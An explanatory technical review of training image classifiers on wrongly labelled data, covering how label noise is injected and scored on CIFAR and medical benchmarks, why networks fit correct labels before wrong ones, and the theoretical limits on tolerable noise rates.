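# Training image classifiers on wrong labels: gradient filtering and related methods as the noise rate rises

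## How label noise is defined, injected and scored on image benchmarks

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in training data, such as a photograph of a truck labeled "automobile" or a harmless skin lesion labeled "melanoma". Large image collections tend to contain some label noise because annotators confuse similar things and labels taken from web pages carry over the errors of those pages. A neural network trained for long enough also fits the wrong labels, which usually makes it classify new images less accurately.

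One family of methods for handling label noise works on gradients, which determine how each training step changes the network. Some skip a step when the gradients from different groups of examples point in conflicting directions. Others drop individual examples or limit how much any one example can affect the step.

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from deliberately corrupted datasets. Researchers take an image dataset whose labels are nearly all correct, corrupt a chosen share of them, train on the result and measure accuracy on images whose labels were left unchanged. But the same reported percentage can mean different amounts of corruption in different papers, and accuracy can be measured at different points in training. Both problems get worse as the share of wrong labels rises.

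### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one of K classes. A neural network classifier uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

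Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The standard choice is cross-entropy. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which for an example with a single label is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label, whether or not the label is correct. If a network gives a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.01 for "ship", the loss is about 0.1 when the label is "truck" and about 4.6 when the photograph is mislabelled as "ship".

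The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, with the step size depending on the learning rate. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each class score is the class's probability, minus one if it is the labelled class. Suppose the network gives a truck image a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.01 for "ship". If the image is correctly labelled, the gradient for the "truck" score is -0.1, so training raises that score slightly. If it is labelled "ship", the gradient is -0.99 for "ship" and 0.9 for "truck", so training raises the "ship" score and lowers the "truck" score much more strongly. A wrong label on an image that the network otherwise classifies correctly therefore has about ten times the effect of a right one, which is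 a large part of the reason for intervening on gradients.

In practice, each update uses the average gradient over a random batch of examples, often 128. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a run may last 40 to 300 epochs. Training accuracy is the share of training images for which the prediction matches the given label, whether or not that label is right, so a network that has fitted every label, including the wrong ones, has a training accuracy of 100%. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on images held back from training.

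### CIFAR and its human labels

Most of this research uses two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Related classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. Researchers treat the official labels of both datasets as correct.

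*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two label sets that contain real human errors. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images. Each CIFAR-10 task had ten images and a base pay of three cents, and three workers did each task independently. The researchers did not use the official labels to accept or reject work, and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, choosing a superclass and then a class within it, with an example image of every class for reference.

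| Label set | Construction | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | majority vote of three workers, random pick if all differ | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N random 1, 2, 3 | first, second or third submitted label | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N coarse | one worker's superclass | 25.60% |
| CIFAR-100N fine | one worker's class | 40.20% |

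The two sets in the table with about 40% noise have different origins. The fine labels of CIFAR-100N come from one worker per image. Wei and colleagues assembled the "worst" set of CIFAR-10N by using a wrong label wherever at least one of three workers had given one, so its noise rate is far above the workers' typical error rate of under 18%. Their figures also show how often all three workers made the same mistake. The workers agreed on the label for 60.27% of the images, so at least one was wrong on the other 39.73%. The "worst" set is wrong on 40.21%. The difference of about half a percentage point, or some 240 images, consists of images to which all three workers independently gave the same wrong label.

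### Where the wrong labels land

The noise rate, written η, is the share of training labels that are actually wrong. It leaves open which classes the errors go to. For that, researchers use a transition matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of true class i carries the label j. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal holds the probabilities that a label is right. With three classes and a rate of 40%, two common kinds of noise look like this:

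| True class | Symmetric: truck | Symmetric: automobile | Symmetric: ship | Asymmetric: truck | Asymmetric: automobile | Asymmetric: ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| automobile | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ship | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, so each off-diagonal entry is η/(K−1), here 0.4/2. Asymmetric noise depends on the true class. In the example, the only errors are trucks labeled as automobiles.

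In the asymmetric half of the table, if the three classes are equally common, only 0.4/3, or about 13%, of all labels are wrong, although a paper could well describe this as 40% asymmetric noise. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10, which Kurucu and colleagues follow, also makes the overall rate lower than the per-class rate. It relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Only five of the ten classes lose labels, so flipping 40% of the labels in each of those classes makes 20% of all labels wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report both numbers in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. On CIFAR-100, the usual recipe moves labels from every class to the next one in its superclass, so 40% asymmetric noise means that 40% of all labels are wrong.

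A third type is instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of a wrong label varies between images of the same class. For example, a blurred truck is more likely than a sharp one to be labeled an automobile. Each image has its own matrix, so no single matrix describes the dataset. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) describes an early model of this type that builds an image's matrix from matrices for its parts.

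Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, use a more direct recipe. They train a network on clean images, apply it to each training image, strike out the true class, and draw the wrong label from the probabilities that remain, so that the errors go where a classifier would be tempted to go. Each image also gets its own chance of being flipped, drawn from a normal distribution around η with a standard deviation of 0.1. (The clean images in question are the test set of the benchmark, a slightly awkward choice, since the noisy training labels then depend on the test data.)

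*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, deriving its label flips from the confusion matrix of a trained reference network, a table of which classes that network mixes up. This looks more realistic than a hand-written list of class pairs, but the noise still depends only on the class, so every cat image is equally likely to be mislabeled. Wei and colleagues found that their human annotators' errors depend on the image, and this difference affects how well remedies work.

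### Two meanings of "50% noise"

Noise percentages are most often misleading for symmetric noise, which can be injected in two ways.

In what may be called the redraw convention, the researcher selects a share p of the training examples and gives each a label drawn at random from all K classes. The true class is among them, so one selected label in K ends up right after all. The actual noise rate is

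η = p × (K−1)/K.

If each label is replaced with probability p by one drawn uniformly from all ten classes, the draw sometimes returns the true label, so p = 50% makes only about 45% of the labels wrong. If the new label must differ from the true one, the same p makes about 50% of them wrong.

| Stated rate | Redraw, 10 classes | Redraw, 100 classes | Must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 19.8% | 20% |
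| 50% | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 79.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 89.1% | 90% |

Both conventions are still used. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) describes both and cites earlier work for each. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) introduced *DivideMix*, an influential method that treats suspect examples as unlabelled. They redraw labels from all classes in their main experiments and report the must-move variant in an appendix. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) also redraws from all classes, and notes that the correct label can be drawn again. The 2026 study of entropy uses must-move, as do Li, Fan and colleagues.

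A related procedure shuffles existing labels instead of drawing new ones. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) randomly picked 25% of MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and permuted their labels among themselves. The ten digits are about equally common, so roughly a tenth of the shuffled images receive the label they had before, and about 75% + 2.5% = 77.5% of all labels are right. His "50%", "75%" and "100%" settings leave about 55%, 32.5% and 10% of labels right.

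Whether a corrupted label is redrawn uniformly from all classes or only from the wrong ones matters little at low noise rates, but at high rates it can decide whether the task is possible. With ten classes and a stated rate of 90%, redrawing from all classes leaves the true class with 19% of the labels on its images and each other class with 9%, so the correct label is still about twice as common as any other. If the label must change to a wrong class, all ten classes get 10% each, and the labels contain no information about the images.

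Some papers leave it unclear whether they used redraw or must-move. The 2024 survey describes its symm-inc variant as a choice among all classes, including the true one, but then gives the probability of each label as η/(K−1), which belongs to must-move. Ma and colleagues repeat this mismatch, though their results suggest which version they used. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images in nine classes, the plain baseline and all ten remedies finish training at 90% symmetric noise with accuracy below 11.1%, the level of random guessing. Under redraw that would be strange, because the true class would still be twice as common as any other label. Under must-move it is roughly what one would expect, because the true class keeps 10% of the labels while each of the eight others gets 11.25%, so a network that learns from these labels learns to rank the true class last. The inference is not certain,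 but the low scores probably reflect a task with no solution rather than the quality of the ten methods.

### The usual protocol

In most experiments, researchers draw the wrong labels once, before training, and keep them for the whole run. If they redrew the labels every epoch, an image would have its true label in some epochs and various wrong ones in others, so the network would have no stable label to memorise. The test labels stay clean, because if half of them were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 50%.

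Researchers then repeat the experiment at several noise rates. Kurucu and colleagues use a common grid of 20, 40, 60 and 80% symmetric noise and 20 and 40% asymmetric noise, with three runs for each setting. Their baseline, a network trained with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, reaches 90.7% accuracy with clean labels, then 76.2, 58.0, 38.7 and 25.2% as the symmetric noise increases. The entropy study instead uses rates from 10 to 50%, and the work on data ambiguation uses 25, 50 and 75%.

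### Which epoch counts

A network trained on noisy labels typically gets better for a while and then worse, as it moves from the right labels to the wrong ones. Its accuracy therefore depends on when somebody measures it. Ma and colleagues report three figures for every method. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. "Last" is the average over the final few epochs. The third is the test accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on a validation set, a portion of data held out for making choices, whose labels are as noisy as those used for training. On PathMNIST with 50% symmetric noise, the choice among these figures changes who wins:

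| Training method | Best epoch | Chosen on noisy validation labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Co-teaching | 92.8% | 87.7% | 82.8% |

Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other. It beats ordinary training by 30 points when both are scored on their last epochs, but does slightly worse when both are scored on their best epoch. Both comparisons are fair, but the first measures whether a method prevents the late decline in accuracy, and the second measures whether it ever exceeds the peak of ordinary training. A paper that compared its own method's best epoch with the baseline's last epoch would report a gain of about 40 points here even if the method had no effect.

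Finding the best epoch also requires the test labels, and its accuracy is too high on average because it is the maximum of many slightly random measurements. Choosing the epoch on noisy validation labels avoids these problems, and for plain cross-entropy the resulting accuracy is less than a point lower. At this noise rate and on this dataset, stopping ordinary training at the right epoch therefore recovers nearly all of the accuracy without any clean labels, which suggests that remedies in general add less than they seem to.

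### Clean labels in the tuning

Most methods have settings, such as a threshold or a weight. Choosing them with clean validation labels gives the method information that a user with a noisy dataset would not have. This advantage probably grows with the noise rate, because a badly chosen setting hurts performance most when noise is high.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares rules for deciding when to stop training, including a family of 16 that need neither clean labels nor held-out data. To pick one of the 16, the researchers split the test set in two, ranked the rules on one half and evaluated the winner on the other half, with different random seeds. This removes the bias of picking and scoring a rule on the same images. As the paper acknowledges, however, the ranking used clean labels even though the chosen rule doesn't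 need them, and this may give the rule an advantage over one selected with noisy validation labels.

In *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024) introduced gradient agreement filtering, which skips updates on which batches disagree. They followed the usual protocol of flipping labels to a random other class and keeping them fixed for the run. In each experiment, they searched for the best disagreement threshold between 0.95 and 1.05. They also lowered the learning rate whenever progress on the validation data stalled, and they reported validation accuracy, with no separate test set. Tuning and scoring on the same data will inflate the results to some degree, but this probably does not explain much of the large gains they found, since searching over six or so thresholds usually adds no more than a few points.

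Clean validation labels do not always help much. *LiLAW* (2025), a method that learns how much weight to give each example, reached 75.2% on a variant of CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, with either a clean or a noisy validation set.

There is a simple reason why noisy validation labels can work. Let a classifier have true accuracy a, and let the validation labels carry symmetric noise at rate η. The classifier agrees with a label if it is right and the label is right, or if it is wrong and the noise happens to have landed on the same wrong class. Its measured accuracy is therefore

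a(1−η) + (1−a) × η/(K−1),

which rises in a straight line with a as long as η is below (K−1)/K. The better of two classifiers also gets the better noisy score. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for uniform symmetric noise below that rate, and shows that it cannot hold for all classifiers and all data under any other kind of noise. In practice selection may still work outside those conditions. With 50% instance-dependent noise, the epoch that Ma and colleagues picked for plain cross-entropy was within half a point of the best.

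The slope of the line, 1 − ηK/(K−1), falls as the noise rate rises. With ten classes it is 0.44 at 50% noise and 0.11 at 80%, so a real difference of two points between two settings shrinks to about 0.9 and 0.2 points respectively. On 5,000 validation images, a tenth of the CIFAR training set, chance alone moves each measured accuracy by about half a point at 80% noise. The better setting still scores higher on average, but the difference is hard to see in any one experiment. Researchers who tune on clean labels avoid this problem, but people who use their methods without clean labels will face it.

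### Two recent protocols

Li, Fan and colleagues (November 2026) describe one of the stricter set-ups. They look for wrong labels in the gradients of a trained network. They drew the symmetric noise once and used the same noisy labels in all five runs of a setting, so the runs differ only in the random seed used for training. The spread over the runs therefore leaves out variation in which labels were wrong, though with 50,000 labels that variation is probably small. To choose the learning rate, they trained with each candidate rate twice, for four epochs, on 90% of the training set and scored it on the noisy labels of the remaining 10%, without using the test set. For some settings, they reused the rate found for a similar one. They decided in advance at which epochs to keep a model, the last being epoch 40, well after test accuracy had peaked.

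Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, propose a training objective that discounts examples with a high loss. For synthetic noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report last-epoch accuracy over three runs, next to baseline figures taken from an earlier paper. For CIFAR-100N, they report best-epoch accuracy over five runs, again to match earlier work. Comparisons within each table are reasonable, but comparisons between the tables can mislead. Plain cross-entropy scores 39.3% on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise and 55.5% on CIFAR-100N, where 40.2% of the labels are wrong. Some of that gap, perhaps most of it, comes from the change of epoch, so it is not good evidence that human errors do far less harm than random ones.

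Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Kurucu and colleagues report 36.5% for the generalised cross-entropy loss, while Birrell and Ebrahimi report 25.8%. For a combination of normalised and reverse cross-entropy, Kurucu and colleagues report the lower score, 45.3% against 55.3%, so the differences can't be explained by one set-up being easier overall. At 20% noise, the two papers differ by about two points or less on both losses. A five-point gain at 80% noise therefore means little unless the baseline comes from the same code and the same noisy labels.

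## Why networks learn right labels first and wrong labels later

The choice of epoch matters so much on noisy data because a network fits most of the right labels before it fits the wrong ones. A likely cause is that clean examples tend to move the parameters in similar directions, while each mislabeled example moves them in a more or less different direction. Gradient methods rely on this difference. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good in small networks and more mixed in large ones.

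### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and left the networks and training settings unchanged. The table gives their results for three networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

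| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes gives a test accuracy of 10%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without any adjustment to its settings for the task. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

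Zhang and colleagues also replaced the labels of only some CIFAR-10 images with randomly drawn ones. The networks fitted the whole training set at every noise level, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of redrawn labels approached 100%. A network that has memorised many wrong labels can therefore still classify many new images correctly, and nobody can tell from a training accuracy of 100% how many of the labels were right.

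### Patterns before exceptions

These results left open whether networks also memorise real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, approached the question through the examples that a network gets right early. They trained a small network for a single epoch, 100 times over, each time from new random parameters and with the data in a new order, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network memorised examples one by one, all of them should be about equally hard. With real data, many examples came out right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data the differences were much smaller. (With random labels they were still somewhat larger than chance would produce, so the network probably used a few shared patterns even there.)

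A second experiment used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 20 and 80% of the labels corrupted. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Both the peak and the final validation accuracy were lower with more noise, so stopping at the best epoch does not recover all the accuracy lost to noise.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how often imperceptible changes to validation images altered the predicted class. These changes did so much more often once the network had started fitting the noise, as one would expect if fitting it required bending the boundaries between classes around individual images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels and only slightly reduced accuracy on real ones.

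### The coherent gradients hypothesis

"Simple patterns first" describes the order of learning without giving a mechanism for it. Chatterjee proposed one, which he called coherent gradients. The argument has four steps:

1. Similar examples have similar gradients, and dissimilar examples have dissimilar ones.
2. The overall gradient is the sum of the gradients of single examples, so it is strongest in directions that many of them share.
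3. Parameters change in proportion to the gradient, so they change fastest in those directions.
4. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once over changes that help only one.

The smallest case has two examples. Suppose there are two equally good ways to fit each of them, one private to the example and one that works for both. The gradient of the first example is then a + g and that of the second is b + g, where a, b and g are at right angles to each other and equally long. The sum is

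a + b + 2g.

Only the shared component has doubled, so the network moves twice as far in the direction that helps both examples.

The advantage grows with the number of examples. If G is the sum of all the gradients and α the learning rate, a small step of −αG lowers the total loss by about α‖G‖², where ‖G‖ is the length of G. Writing gᵢ for the gradient of example i and multiplying out the square gives

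‖G‖² = Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ gᵢ·gⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples. Let there be m examples, each with a gradient of length one. The first sum is then m. If the gradients are all at right angles, every product in the second sum is zero and ‖G‖² = m. If they all point the same way, each of the m(m−1) products is one and ‖G‖² = m + m(m−1) = m². For 100 examples, the same learning rate lowers the loss 100 times as fast in the aligned case as in the orthogonal one.

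The hypothesis also connects speed with generalisation, which is how well the network does on new images. If thousands of examples support a direction, removing one of them hardly changes it, and what the network learns along that direction should hold for new images too. A direction that comes from a single example would vanish without that example, so progress along it is memorisation.

### Clean and wrong examples on MNIST

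Label noise can test this, since an image with a wrong label is less like the others that carry that label. Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on MNIST at stated noise rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Because he shuffled labels, the actual rates were about a tenth lower. He used plain gradient descent with batches of 100 for 100,000 steps, or about 170 epochs, enough to reach 100% training accuracy in all five cases. The noisier the labels, the longer the network took to reach a given training accuracy. At the mixed noise rates, it learned correctly labeled examples faster than mislabeled ones.

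Chatterjee measured how much clean and mislabeled examples each contributed to training by splitting the overall gradient G into a part from each group. The dot product of G with a group's part, divided by ‖G‖², gives that group's share of the loss reduction at that step, and the two shares add up to one. He estimated the shares from 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights.

At stated noise rates of 25% and 50%, clean examples accounted for most of the reduction in training loss at first. The network fitted them within a few steps, and wrong examples then accounted for most of the reduction during most of the remaining training. The early lead of the clean examples is weak evidence by itself, since they were also the larger group. The crossover is stronger evidence, because it disappeared when Chatterjee shuffled which examples counted as clean and which as wrong while keeping the group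 sizes the same.

At 75% noise, the wrong examples supplied more of the reduction from the start, so there was no crossover. Chatterjee attributes this to their number, since each one's gradient is weak but there are about twice as many wrong examples as clean ones. A typical clean example still seemed to contribute more than a typical wrong one over the first ten steps, though he called that result "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

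The 75% result also shows how far real gradients are from the ideal case. In a sample of 400 with about 130 clean examples, perfectly aligned clean gradients would contribute 130² = 16,900 to ‖G‖², against 270 from wrong gradients at right angles to every other gradient. The clean examples did not dominate in this way, so they must share only a small part of their gradients, or the wrong examples must share something as well. The small sample probably also understates the clean examples' contribution to ‖G‖², because the contribution from the part they share grows with the square of the number of examples, while the contribution from the part unique to each example grows only in proportion to that number.

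Chatterjee went on to clip the most extreme values among the examples' gradients, which reduced overfitting, as the hypothesis predicts.

### A linear model in which the order can be proved

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier, a much simpler model than a neural network. They train it by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss to separate two round clouds of points, one for each class, centred at v and −v, where v is a vector of length one. They replace each label, with probability Δ, with the result of a fair coin toss. Half of the tosses give the right label, so the noise rate η is Δ/2.

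The theorem needs two further assumptions. The spread of the clouds in any one direction must be small. The number of dimensions must also lie between (1−η) times the number of points and the number of points itself. With 1,000 points and 20% wrong labels, that means more than 800 and fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The guarantees hold with a probability that approaches one as both numbers grow:

- Early in training, each step moves the classifier towards the correct separator. Measured against the true classes, its accuracy on the wrongly labelled training points rises from about one half to more than 99.99%.
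- Over the same period, the clean points lose influence on the gradient and the wrong ones gain it.
- With unlimited training, the classifier fits every label, including all the wrong ones.

The first phase follows from simple counting. At the start, the classifier is about equally unsure of every point, so all points pull about equally hard. A clean point pulls by one unit on average in the direction of v, and a wrong point pulls by one unit against it. The average pull is

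(1−η) − η = 1 − 2η,

which is 0.6 at 20% wrong labels, 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. (Liu and colleagues write out the proof for noise rates up to 25% and note that it extends to any rate below 50%.) Two classes are a hard case in this respect, since every wrong label pulls in exactly the opposite direction. With ten classes, symmetric noise spreads the wrong pulls over nine classes.

In the second phase, the classifier already points roughly along v, and the remaining gradient points in other directions. The classifier has enough dimensions to fit each wrong label separately along these directions.

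The influence of right and wrong labels changes during training because of the error term p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a one for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. This term is the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores. In any network trained with cross-entropy, an example's gradient with respect to the weights is this term multiplied by a matrix that depends on the image and the network but not on the label, so a wrong label can affect the gradient only through p − y.

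If an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the error term p − y for the labelled class is −0.9, whether the label is right or wrong. Later, the network gives most truck images a probability of 0.99 for "truck" and, say, 0.001 for "ship". The term has then shrunk to −0.01 for a truck labelled correctly and grown to −0.999 for one labelled "ship". If 10% of the labels are wrong, there are nine clean examples for each wrong one, but their error terms add up to only 0.09 in magnitude, so the wrong examples supply about eleven times as much error as all the clean ones.

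Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the wrongly labelled images, then later predicted their wrong labels. Their remedy, early-learning regularisation, adds a term to the loss that keeps the gradients of clean examples from fading.

The theorem shows that the two phases can occur without depth or anything else specific to neural networks. It doesn't establish that the phases in deep networks have the same cause. Its data, two round clouds of points, also differ greatly from photographs, in which some members of a class look nothing like the rest.

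### Measuring alignment in large networks

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) tested the hypothesis on ImageNet in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. They divide ‖G‖², the squared length of the sum of the per-example gradients, by the sum of their squared lengths. For m gradients of equal length, this ratio is 1 if they are all at right angles to each other and m if they are identical. The ratio can be read as the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps in a training step.

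For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, this number peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 real images and stayed near 20 during most of the learning. When the researchers replaced the images with random pixels, it usually stayed below 5. When they gave random labels to half of the real images, the clean examples were more aligned than the mislabeled ones, and the network learned the clean examples much faster. This agrees with the MNIST result.

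Even the peak value of 40 is small. If all the gradients were equally long, it would correspond to an average cosine of about 0.0008 between the gradients of two images. Two individual gradients are almost at right angles even at peak alignment, and their shared component becomes visible only in a sum over many examples.

Gradient alignment can also be high when a network does not generalise. When Chatterjee and Zielinski repeated the random-pixel experiment with AlexNet, the measure again reached 40, as high as for real images in ResNet-50, although a network can only memorise random pixels. Real images still scored more than twice as high in AlexNet and peaked earlier. A breakdown by layer suggested that the high score for random images came from the later layers, which treated many images alike. In the first layer, the gradients of these images were almost exactly at right angles to one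 another, so the network probably memorised them there. The researchers call their whole-network measure "a rather blunt instrument". Any method that compares complete gradients has the same weakness, because averaging over the whole network can hide differences between clean and wrong examples that appear in only a few layers.

Wrongly labeled examples may also share some gradient directions with each other, which would help explain why test accuracy falls when a network fits them. If fitting a wrong label changed only the network's output for that one image, it would do little harm to accuracy on new images.

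### Hard examples and wrong examples

A more practical difficulty is that some clean examples have unusual gradients too. Chatterjee and Zielinski built two datasets from ImageNet, one of images that ResNet-50 reliably learns early and one of images it reliably learns late. The late ones were much less aligned with each other. But when the researchers trained the network on one image at a time, early and late images took about the same number of steps. An image is hard, on this evidence, because it has little in common with the others, and the same would be true of a wrongly labelled one. (The late set probably contains some of ImageNet's own labelling errors, so part of the difference may come from those.)

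A method that removes unusual gradients will therefore also remove some rare but correctly labelled images. This can lower test accuracy, because a network may have to memorise such images to do well on similar ones in the test set. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites earlier work which found that high test accuracy requires some memorisation.

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, looked for a difference between hard and mislabeled examples on the "worst" label set of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of the labels are human errors. For each image and each class, they measured how well the training gradient agreed with the gradient that would raise the probability of that class. Early in training, the agreement was highest for the true class on both correctly labeled and mislabeled examples. Later, on the mislabeled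 examples, it became higher for the given label than for the true class. This is direct evidence that networks also learn right labels before wrong ones when the errors are human.

In the same experiment, some correctly labelled dogs had losses as high as those of cats labelled "dog", so no threshold on the loss could separate these hard examples from the wrong ones. The trend in the predictions could separate them, because the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class for the hard dogs, while the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog" for the mislabelled cats.

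Pan and colleagues added this signal to a common method that trains only on low-loss examples. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose from 63.95% to 65.17% with 50% symmetric noise, and from 65.29% to 68.84% with 40% asymmetric noise. They attribute the larger gain to the structure of asymmetric noise. If many trucks are labeled "automobile", their gradients point in similar directions, so the network learns this error quickly and the losses of mislabeled examples overlap more with those of hard, correctly labeled ones. Uniformly random errors are easier for any method that relies on mislabeled examples having conflicting gradients.

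*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical images. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. During training, it falls steadily for most correctly labelled images and stays high for most mislabelled ones. But a hard, correctly labelled image of a harmless mole had nearly the same entropy curve as an image of another mole wrongly labelled "melanoma". The paper's method therefore adds up the entropy over training, counting it as positive in epochs where the prediction matches the given label and negative in epochs where it does not.

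The F1 score for detection combines the share of flagged images that are wrongly labelled with the share of wrongly labelled images that the method flags. On a dataset of skin lesions with 50% noise modelled on a classifier's own confusions, adding the sign to entropy raised F1 from 63.7% to 79.9%. Entropy without the sign did worse than flagging every image, which would score 67% at that noise rate. With symmetric noise, the signed version scored 50.4% at a noise rate of 10% and 83.9% at 50%. Much of that rise comes from the larger share of wrong labels, since flagging every image would score only 18% at the lower rate. At 10% noise there are nine correctly labelled images for every wrongly labelled one, so even a small proportion of hard images among them is enough to fill the list of suspects with correct labels.

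## How many wrong labels a learner can tolerate in principle

Random label errors pull a network in conflicting directions and partly cancel, so a learner with enough labelled examples can do well even when most of the labels are wrong. For symmetric noise over many classes, the limit on the noise rate is much higher than 50%, but the amount of data needed rises steeply long before the noise rate reaches that limit. The limit is 50% in two related problems, namely noise that moves a class's labels to one other class and averages designed to withstand an adversary.

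### When the right label stops being the most common

Suppose somebody collects many labels for images that look just like a given truck. As long as "truck" is the most common of these labels, a learner with enough data can find the right class by predicting the most common label. Under symmetric noise, each label is "truck" with probability 1−η and any particular wrong class with probability η/(K−1), so the right label is the most common one when

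1 − η > η/(K−1).

With K classes and symmetric noise at rate η, the correct label is more common than any wrong one when 1−η > η/(K−1), which simplifies to η < (K−1)/K. This identifiability limit is 50% for two classes, 67% for three, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. On CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, 10% of the images in each class keep their correct label and about 0.9% get each of the 99 wrong ones, so the correct label is still eleven times as common as any wrong one.

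At the limit, the labels carry no information about the true class. Above it, the correct label is the rarest one, so only a learner designed to predict the rarest label could still find the true class.

### Errors that all go to one class

If all the mislabeled images in a class get the same wrong label, the right label remains the most common only if 1−η > η, where η is the noise rate within that class. The limit is therefore 50%, however many classes there are. The standard asymmetric recipe for CIFAR-10 changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so it reaches this limit when 25% of all labels are wrong. The 50% limit is probably why experiments with asymmetric noise usually stop at η = 40%.

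This limit applies to a learner that predicts the most common label. The labels may still contain enough information for one that knows more about the noise. For example, if 60% of truck images and all automobile images are labeled "automobile", the most common label is the same for both classes, but the difference in rates is enough to tell them apart.

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) gives a correction that does this. For two classes, it subtracts from each estimated class probability the rate at which the noise turns the other class into that one. The truck image's probabilities of 0.4 for "truck" and 0.6 for "automobile" become 0.4 and 0, and the automobile image's 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.4. The correction requires good estimates of the two error rates, which must add up to less than one. If half of all cats are labeled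 "dog" and half of all dogs are labeled "cat", the rates add up to one and no correction can help.

### What the breakdown point measures

Some training methods replace the mean gradient with a robust average, such as the median. The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of its inputs that must be corrupted to move the result arbitrarily far. A single corrupted number can do this to the mean if it is large enough. For the median, at least half the numbers must be corrupted.

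The breakdown point assumes an adversary who can choose the corrupted values freely. Random wrong labels are a much weaker form of corruption, because under cross-entropy the gradient for each class score stays between −1 and 1 whatever the label, and errors spread over many classes partly cancel.

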